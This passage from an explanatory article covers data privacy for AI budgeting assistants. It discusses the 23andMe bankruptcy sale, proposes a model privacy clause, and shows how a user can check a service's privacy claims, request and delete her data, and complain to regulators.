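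Hiro gave users a date, a copy of their records and a clear statement about the buyer, and other companies should do the same. But this was an easy case, because OpenAI seems to have wanted the staff more than the product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Personal Finance Platform Hiro* reports that Hiro had fewer than 50 employees. A buyer that wants the customers will usually want their records too. Users also have no way to check Hiro's own account of the deletion.

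### What happened to 23andMe's data

Privacy commitments are harder to uphold in insolvency because the company owes money and its data may be one of the few valuable things it has left. 23andMe, for example, had about 13 million customers. Its founder, Anne Wojcicki, set up a non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, whose $305 million offer for the business beat the drug company Regeneron's $256 million.

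More than 30 states objected at first. Five of them, including California and Texas, kept arguing that their genetic-privacy laws required each customer's separate consent before 23andMe could transfer the data. 23andMe then restructured the deal to put the data and the rest of the business into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh ruled that moving data to the company's own subsidiary for this purpose didn't require consent, and that the laws didn't restrict who could own the subsidiary.

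The court's privacy ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, wanted customers to opt in anyway. He thought a typical customer was very unlikely to have understood that the company could sell their data in a bankruptcy. Walsh refused, partly because customers would be dealing with the same staff under the same privacy policy. An opt-in rule might also have led 23andMe to give TTAM ownership through a reorganisation plan instead, which needed no customer consent. That plan would have cost perhaps $20 million more and left out the extra privacy commitments TTAM had offered.

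Under those commitments, TTAM must always let customers delete their data, and can pass genetic data to a later owner only if that owner is a qualified US organisation that adopts its privacy policies. The court also ordered TTAM to comply with outside audits and give summaries to state regulators who ask, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*. The Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory* says the state will keep monitoring deletion rights. California dropped its appeal of the sale in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025).

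About 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts by the time of the sale hearing. Others couldn't delete theirs because they had lost their login details or had died. The outcome was fairly mild because the buyer planned to run the same business. Walsh didn't decide whether a sale to Regeneron would have been acceptable, and said that moving data to an affiliate that markets drugs could still break the state laws.

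Dana's conversations would have less protection. The genetic-privacy laws don't cover them, and a transfer to a new owner might not count as a sale under California's general privacy law. The federal financial privacy rules also let a company pass customer data to a buyer of its business without offering an opt-out.

People also can't count on compensation from an insolvent company. In May 2026 California sued the former 23andMe over a 2023 data breach. In July Walsh ruled that the reorganisation plan barred the state from seeking money but not other remedies (Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026)).

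### A model clause

The start-up with 50,000 users could put the following terms in its contract and privacy policy, after a lawyer has adapted them. "Your data" means everything the user provides or lets the company fetch, their conversations, and anything the company infers from these. It includes any version of this data that keeps a separate record for the user, even if the record doesn't name them.

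1. **Sale.** We will not exchange your data for money or anything else of value, except in a change of ownership under part 5.
2. **Sharing.** We will not disclose your data for advertising, even as hashed contact details, or use it to choose ads ourselves. Our contractors may use it only to provide our service to you.
3. **Anonymised data.** We will release only statistics about groups of at least 1,000 users. We will add enough noise to keep the total epsilon for each user at or below 0.5 a year. Recipients may not use the statistics for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs.
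4. **Training.** We will not train AI models on your data, or let anyone else do so, unless you agree separately. Rating a reply does not count as agreement.
5. **Change of control.** If our company or your data is about to get a new owner, for any reason, we will tell you at least 30 days before. We will delete your data before the change unless you agree to let the new owner have it and the new owner accepts these terms.
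6. **Deletion.** When you delete something, we and our contractors will delete every copy within 30 days, including memories and estimates based on it, and backups within 60 days. We will keep a copy longer only if the law requires it, and use it for nothing else. We cannot recall published statistics or remove your data from models you agreed to let us train.
7. **Changes.** We may weaken these terms only for users who expressly agree. If we break them, we will refund your last 12 months of fees, and you will not have to prove harm.

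| Part | Loophole it closes | Cost to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Swapping data for services; selling coded records as "not personal" | About $20,000 a year at Yodlee's estimated rate |
| Sharing | Matching users through hashed email addresses; choosing ads in-house | No ad income, and less efficient marketing |
| Anonymised data | Using "anonymised" to mean only that the names are gone | No local or weekly figures to sell; specialist help with the noise |
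| Training | Settings that are on by default; ratings that override an opt-out | Fewer real examples to learn from |
| Change of control | Selling the company's shares instead of its data; treating silence as consent | A lower sale price; if only 20% of users agree, the buyer gets 10,000 records |
| Deletion | Copies left in memories, estimates and contractors' systems | Engineers' time to track every copy |
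| Changes | Policy updates that nobody reads; lawsuits that fail for lack of provable harm | Up to $3 million in refunds, a full year's revenue |

The law firm Loeb & Loeb gives companies nearly the opposite advice about changes of ownership, which is to qualify old statements such as "We don't share your data" and disclose every transaction that might happen. This leaves the company free to sell itself, and it is honest if users read the disclosure. But users have to trust an owner they can't yet name.

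The change-of-control part applies to a new owner "for any reason" because US bankruptcy law can override terms that take effect only when a company becomes insolvent. Including it in the formal policy also helps because, if that policy prohibits transfers to outsiders on the day a company files for bankruptcy, a sale that would break the policy needs a privacy ombudsman's review and the court's approval. The court could still approve the sale, and creditors might challenge the deletion of records they could have sold. No court seems to have tested a clause like this on AI conversations, so the start-up should also delete old records while it is still solvent.

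The start-up should publish the clause only when it can do what the clause promises. Its AI supplier must have agreed not to train on users' questions, and its contractors must be able to delete records within 30 days. The clause doesn't bind Plaid or the users' banks, and the start-up should say so beside it.

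## How a user can check a service's claims

Dana can compare what a company promises users with what it offers business customers, how its website behaves, and what it sends back when she asks for her data. She may find a contradiction or a missing record. Users can't inspect a company's contracts or servers, so she can't see a private sale or confirm that a record has been deleted from a backup. The checks below start with the quickest, so she can skip the rest if an early result is bad.

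### Ten minutes with the policy and the business

The best time for these checks is before linking an account. Dana can search the policy for "sell", "share", "anonymised", "de-identified", "aggregate", "train", "improve" and "merger", then read the sentences around each word.

| Check | Good result | Bad result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the service | The same named company in the policy, the app store and the bill | No company name, or a policy written for another product | Who funds the company |
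| How it earns money | A subscription, or commissions that it explains | A free service with no ads and no explanation | Income from private contracts |
| Sale and sharing | The company rules out both | It rules out only selling | Whether it keeps the promise |
| De-identified data | It describes what leaves the company and who receives it | "We may share anonymised data", with no definition | Whether the data is really anonymous |
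| Training | Only with the user's separate agreement | On by default, or hidden in "improve our services" | What it has already trained on |
| Change of control | Deletion or fresh consent before a transfer | Free transfer to any new owner | What a bankruptcy court would allow |

It is worth spending two of the ten minutes on the company's pages for business customers. A company that sells data has to tell buyers about it, so a user may learn more from an offer of "consumer insights" or "intent data" on those pages than from the privacy policy.

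A user can also look for a "Do Not Sell or Share" link at the bottom of the company's homepage. Under the regulations of California's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), a business can leave out both the link and the notice it leads to only if it neither sells nor shares personal data and says so in its privacy policy. If a company covered by California's law has no link or notice, and its policy denies selling data but doesn't mention sharing, it has either left out the required statement about sharing or failed to offer a required opt-out. It also can't sell or share data it collected while the notice was missing unless users consent. A link isn't a bad sign in itself, because the company may have it only because it advertises its own product on other sites.

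### How much weight to give an app-store label

Google Play and Apple's App Store show a short privacy label for each app, listing the kinds of data the app collects. Developers fill in these labels themselves, so a label that lists little or no data collection is only weak evidence that the app protects privacy.

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the privacy labels of 6,051 Android apps with their privacy policies, using an AI model to read the policies. For financial information, the two disagreed about collection in 43.9% of apps and about sharing in 41.4%. Usually the developer had disclosed a practice in the policy but left it out of the label.

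Some of these differences break no rule. Google lets developers leave service providers out of the "shared" part of the label, so an app can send data to an analytics company and still display "No data shared with third parties". The researchers also treated a vague statement such as "we may share your information" as covering every kind of data the app collected, which probably increased the number of mismatches. A mismatch shows that the developer's two accounts differ, but not which one is wrong.

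*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) also examined app code. It found discrepancies between label and policy for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. In the games, the labels covered only 36.4% of the places where the code could request sensitive data such as location or financial information, while the policies covered 66.8%. Some of that code may never run, and budgeting apps may differ from games. But the policy was more complete than the label in both studies, so Dana should rely on the policy when the two differ.

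Apps rarely change their privacy labels. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed 926,240 iPhone apps for four years and found that fewer than 6% had changed their label. Some developers said they couldn't see what other companies' code inside their apps collected. Many also valued the label as marketing.

A privacy label that lists tracking is more informative than one that lists none, because a developer has little reason to declare tracking that doesn't happen. If Dana sees "Data Used to Track You" on an app whose maker promises never to share data, she should ask why. The label "Data Not Collected" is wrong on an app that stores bank transactions on its servers.

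### An hour with old policies, settings and connections

| Check | Good result | Bad result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the policy with older versions | Promises stay the same or get stronger | A promise has disappeared | Why the company changed it |
| Set the controls, take dated screenshots and look again in a month | The choices are still in place | A setting has switched itself back on | What the company does with the data internally |
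| Send a Global Privacy Control signal | The site confirms the opt-out | No confirmation, or the service's ads follow the user to other sites | Sales that don't involve the browser |
| Review connections at the bank and the aggregator | Only the apps and accounts the user chose | A forgotten app, or a link that survived disconnection | Copies the app has already made |
| Sign up with an email address used nowhere else | Only the service writes to it | A lender or shop writes to it | Whether the address leaked through a sale or a breach |

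The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages. Dana can compare today's policy with the one from the day she joined and look for missing sentences, such as the denial of sharing that OpenAI removed in April.

Automated comparisons are faster but can mislead. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in May OpenAI replaced its instructions for sending privacy requests with a description of users' rights. In June OpenAI still listed its privacy portal and email address on another page, so the change may not have made requests harder. Dana should read both versions and check whether a missing sentence has moved elsewhere before she concludes that a service has dropped a promise.

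A user can send a Global Privacy Control signal by turning on a setting in some browsers. Other browsers need an extension, which might itself read her chats. California will require browsers to offer such a signal from 1 January 2027, according to the *Annual Report 2025* from CalPrivacy (the newer name for the CPPA). Since January 2026, a business covered by California's law has had to let people confirm that it has applied their opt-out. CalPrivacy's *Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect* suggests a message such as "Opt-Out Request Honored".

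That confirmation matters because many sites have ignored the signal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 sites. Among those that seemed to sell or share data and stored a readable opt-out status, only 45% fully opted the visitor out in April 2024.

The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) describes a more recent audit of more than 7,000 popular sites by the privacy firm webXray. The audit found that Google kept tracking visitors despite the opt-out signal in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products. Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for operations and may remain after an opt-out. Microsoft's point is fair, since a cookie alone doesn't show that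 anyone sold or shared data.

Ads that follow a user from site to site are better evidence, and users can notice them without special software. Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* found that 12 of 40 online retailers appeared to show such ads on other sites despite the opt-out signal. Dana could turn the signal on in a fresh browser profile, visit the assistant's pricing page, and see whether its ads appear on other sites over the next few days. Seeing none would not prove that the company honors the signal, because it may not be advertising that week.

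Many banks have a page that lists connected apps, and Plaid has a similar one called Plaid Portal. Dana should check both. A bank may not list an app that signs in with her username and password, because this can look like an ordinary login to the bank. Changing the password usually stops that kind of access.

### Several weeks: request, delete and request again

Dana's strongest test is to request a copy of her data, because she already knows much of what the company should hold. Before asking, she should list about ten items to look for, including a payment, a chat, a saved memory and an uploaded file. She can also create a harmless marker by telling the assistant that she is saving $1,137 for a blue canoe. If that message is in her chats but not in the copy, the copy is incomplete.

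California's rules set deadlines for the companies they cover. If Dana asks on 7 December 2026, the company must confirm receipt of the request within ten business days, by 21 December, and answer within 45 calendar days, by 21 January 2027. It can take up to 90 days in total, until 7 March, if it explains why.

| Step | Good result | Bad result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | Chats, transactions, memories, files and inferences all appear | A known item is missing, or the company ignores the deadline | Records that the user doesn't know to look for |
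| Deletion | The company lists what it deleted, what it kept and why | "Your request is complete", with no details | Whether backups or trained models still contain the data |
| Second copy | Only a record of the deletion request remains | An old chat or the canoe comes back | Records that the company kept without the user's identity |

Some gaps in the first copy are legitimate. Under the CPPA rules, a company must not send Social Security numbers, account numbers or passwords, but it must say that it holds them. The copy must include data held by the company's service providers. A copy normally covers the past 12 months, so Dana should ask for everything since 1 January 2022, the earliest date the rules allow.

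If the company refuses part of the request, it has to give its reasons and send the rest. Those reasons can be useful to Dana. A budgeting service might answer that her transactions come under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and she would learn that the company considers itself a financial institution.

A company can meet a deletion request in California by erasing the data, de-identifying it or adding it to aggregate figures. The second copy could come back empty in all three cases, so Dana should ask which method the company used. The company can leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or uses it for a sale or another commercial purpose. If it has sold or shared her data, it must tell the recipients to delete it too, or explain in detail why it can't.

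If the service lets Dana delete her data without closing her account, she should keep the account open until the second copy arrives. Once the account is closed, the company may be unable to verify who she is, and then it must refuse to send anything specific. She should also plan when to make her access requests, because a company has to answer only two from the same person in 12 months.

OpenAI's figures suggest that large services can handle these requests quickly. The newest ones, in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), cover users worldwide in 2024:

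| Request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 1,633,452 | 534 | 0.03% |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

OpenAI says it responded in less than 72 hours on average. At that speed, with 30 days for deletion, Dana could finish the test in about five weeks. But OpenAI counts partial answers as completed, so its figures don't show how many people received everything. OpenAI says one reason it denies requests is that it can't verify the account.

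People seem much more willing to press a button than to write to a company. In 2025, xAI counted 229,589 data downloads by US users through its settings. Its privacy team received 20 access requests and 65 deletion requests from people who identified themselves as Californians. The groups differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. A service that accepts requests only by email will probably get very few, however much its users care about privacy.

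### A worked example: Tallyfern

Tallyfern is an invented budgeting assistant. It is free, has no ads and links to bank accounts through an aggregator. Its page for business customers offers "consumer intent trends". Its homepage has no opt-out link or notice. Dana finds five relevant clauses in the policy:

| Clause | What is good about it | What is wrong with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We never sell your personal data." | It is clear, and has no exception for particular buyers | It doesn't mention sharing, and may not cover data that Tallyfern calls anonymised | Incomplete |
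| "We may share anonymised insights with partners." | It admits that something leaves the company | It defines none of "anonymised", "insights" and "partners" | Fail until explained |
| "We use your information to provide and improve our services." | It limits use to Tallyfern's own services | It could include training AI models and creating data products | Unclear |
| "You can delete your account at any time." | Users don't need a reason | It gives no deadline and doesn't mention chats, memories or suppliers' copies | Incomplete |
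| "If we are acquired, your information may transfer to the new owner." | It is honest | Users get no notice or choice | Fail |

The first two clauses can both be true if the "insights" are national totals, since Tallyfern may then be selling statistics that reveal nothing about Dana. But "never sell" may be false if the insights are coded rows like the one headed k7f2 in the earlier example. It's unclear from the policy which they are, though the free service and the page for businesses suggest that the insights bring in money.

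Dana shouldn't link her bank yet. She can send Tallyfern four questions:

1. Does anything you give partners contain a separate row, code or score for each user or household? If so, which fields does it include?
2. Who received insights in the past 12 months, what did they give you in return, and what does the contract forbid them to do?
3. What is the smallest group that a published or shared figure can cover, and how have you tested whether someone could identify a user?
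4. Can I keep my data out of future insights and AI training, and which copies would remain if I deleted my account?

She should ask for a reply within two weeks, since these questions carry no legal deadline unless she combines them with a formal access request. Here are three replies she might get:

| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your privacy is our top priority. We share only anonymised data, comply with all applicable laws and have a SOC 2 report." | F | It repeats the policy and answers none of the questions. A security report doesn't reveal what partners receive. |
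| "Partners pay a licence fee for user-level records. We remove names and replace each email address with a hash. Contracts ban re-identification. You can opt out by email." | D | It is a direct answer, but the records are pseudonymised and partners pay for them. The promise never to sell personal data is probably false. |
| "Two research firms pay us $60,000 a year for quarterly averages by state. Each average covers at least 1,000 users and is rounded to the nearest $100. No file has a row or code for a user. Contracts ban resale, re-identification and use in lending. If you opt out, we leave you and your chats out of future figures and training. We delete everything else within 30 days, and backups within 60. A sample is attached." | B | It answers nearly everything and gives Dana a file to inspect. It doesn't describe any re-identification test, and she can't confirm that there are only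 two buyers. |

After the first reply, Dana should ask once more and then choose another service. After the second, she should keep the email, because it contradicts the policy in the company's own words and would support a complaint.

The third reply is good enough for most people. With groups of 1,000 and that rounding, a differencing attack could misestimate Dana's savings by up to about $100,000, far more than the $14,100 she has. Combining several tables could still reveal more than a single table does, so the reply doesn't get an A. If Tallyfern is lying, Dana has a specific false statement in writing instead of a vague one.

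### Whether people protect themselves while they chat

A user who checks a service carefully can still disclose private data by pasting in one document. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The tasks included searching contracts and drafting emails, and the documents contained invented names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The students didn't know that the study was about privacy.

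In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. None used the settings for training or memory, although both were available from the profile icon. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain details, such as a name or a Social Security number. It gave options to remove or disguise them and displayed the two settings. Eight students then used or looked into the settings, and five changed at least one or used it to protect their data.

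By design, the panel did not flag financial and health details. Four students noticed unflagged information, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing about it. Only one student looked for more to remove. People may assume that whatever a privacy tool doesn't flag is safe to send.

Some of the students' reasoning was also mistaken. One copied an insurance document starting just below the name and said, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." The other details in the document could still identify Dana. Another student stopped disguising details after opting out of training and turning memory off, though neither setting prevents the company from storing the chat.

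Ten students are too few to show how common any of this is, and people may take more care with their own records than with invented ones. But these students knew more about computers than most people do, and they still didn't look for the settings until the panel put them on the screen. Dana will probably do better if she decides what to share before she opens the chat, when she isn't yet busy with her problem.

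### Getting useful advice with less exposure

*Four Things to Consider Before You Connect Your Bank Account to AI* (Christensen, 2026) recommends giving an assistant rounded numbers and broad categories. Christensen, a financial counsellor at Utah State University, points out that people can get useful help without linking an account.

The table shows how rounding the three figures behind Dana's question about quitting changes the answer:

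| Figures | Pay | Spending | Savings | Months her savings would last | Months until she has saved six months' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $6,825 | $4,700 | $14,100 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Nearest $100 | $6,800 | $4,700 | $14,100 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Nearest $500 | $7,000 | $4,500 | $14,000 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| To $500, always on the cautious side | $6,500 | $5,000 | $14,000 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Rounding to $100 barely changes the result. Rounding to $500 hardly affects how long Dana's savings would last, but it moves the date when she could leave by more than a month. That date depends on the gap between her pay and spending, and a small error in either figure can be a large share of the gap. Dana should work out the gap herself and tell the assistant that she saves about $2,100 a month.

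Categories hide more than rounding does. "Medical, $50 a month" reveals much less than the name of a pharmacy and a migraine drug. But with only categories, the assistant can't spot a duplicate charge, suggest a cheaper pharmacy or find a subscription Dana has forgotten. For those jobs it needs individual transactions, and she could paste in a month of them with the sensitive rows removed.

Linking a single account is a compromise. Suppose $1,900 of Dana's $4,700 in spending goes on a credit card and the rest comes straight from her checking account. If she links only the checking account, the assistant can sort $2,800, or about 60% of her spending. The card bill appears as one payment, and she would have to type in her savings figure because that account isn't linked. Before choosing, she should check which account contains the most sensitive payments. She pays the pharmacy with her debit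 card, so linking only the credit card would keep that payment out.

Dana can also leave out her reasons, since her manager, her husband and her medical leave don't change the arithmetic. The advice may be worse, though, because someone who takes a monthly prescription needs to think about health insurance before leaving a job. She could ask about insurance in a separate temporary chat, without mentioning her employer or her savings. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can use existing memories unless she turns off personalisation before she starts, and saving the chat turns it into an ordinary one.

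Christensen suggests trying the bank's own assistant first, because the bank already has the customer's records. That works well for questions about past spending. But the bank doesn't yet know that Dana wants to quit, and she may ask it for a loan next year. She might prefer to share her plans with a company that doesn't know her name.

### Where to complain

Dana should first complain to the company in writing and keep copies of the policy, her screenshots, her request and the reply. If that doesn't work, the right agency depends on the problem:

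| Problem | Where to complain in the United States |
|---|---|
| The company broke a privacy or security promise | Federal Trade Commission and the state attorney general |
| A company covered by California's privacy law ignored an opt-out, access or deletion request | CalPrivacy |
| A similar company in another state with a privacy law did the same | The state attorney general |
| A credit report is wrong and the credit bureau won't correct it | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) |
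| A bank or data aggregator won't stop or explain access to an account | CFPB, and the bank's own regulator if the bank is at fault |

People in the EU can complain to their national data protection authority, and people in the UK to the Information Commissioner's Office.

The FTC doesn't settle individual disputes, but it uses complaints to decide what to investigate. The CFPB normally forwards a complaint to the company and asks for a response, so it may be the better choice for someone who wants an answer. If a state exempts financial institutions from its privacy law, its attorney general may still be able to act under a broader law against deceptive business practices.

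Californians whose data has already reached brokers can also use DROP, a state website that sends a single deletion request to every registered data broker. It opened on 1 January 2026, and since 1 August brokers have had to process new requests every 45 days. JD Supra's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports more than 215,000 requests and 537 registered brokers early in the scheme. DROP doesn't delete what Tallyfern collected from Dana directly, and it can't reach a buyer that hasn't registered. A broker also has to match the request to her records, which may be impossible if it bought them under a code instead of her name.
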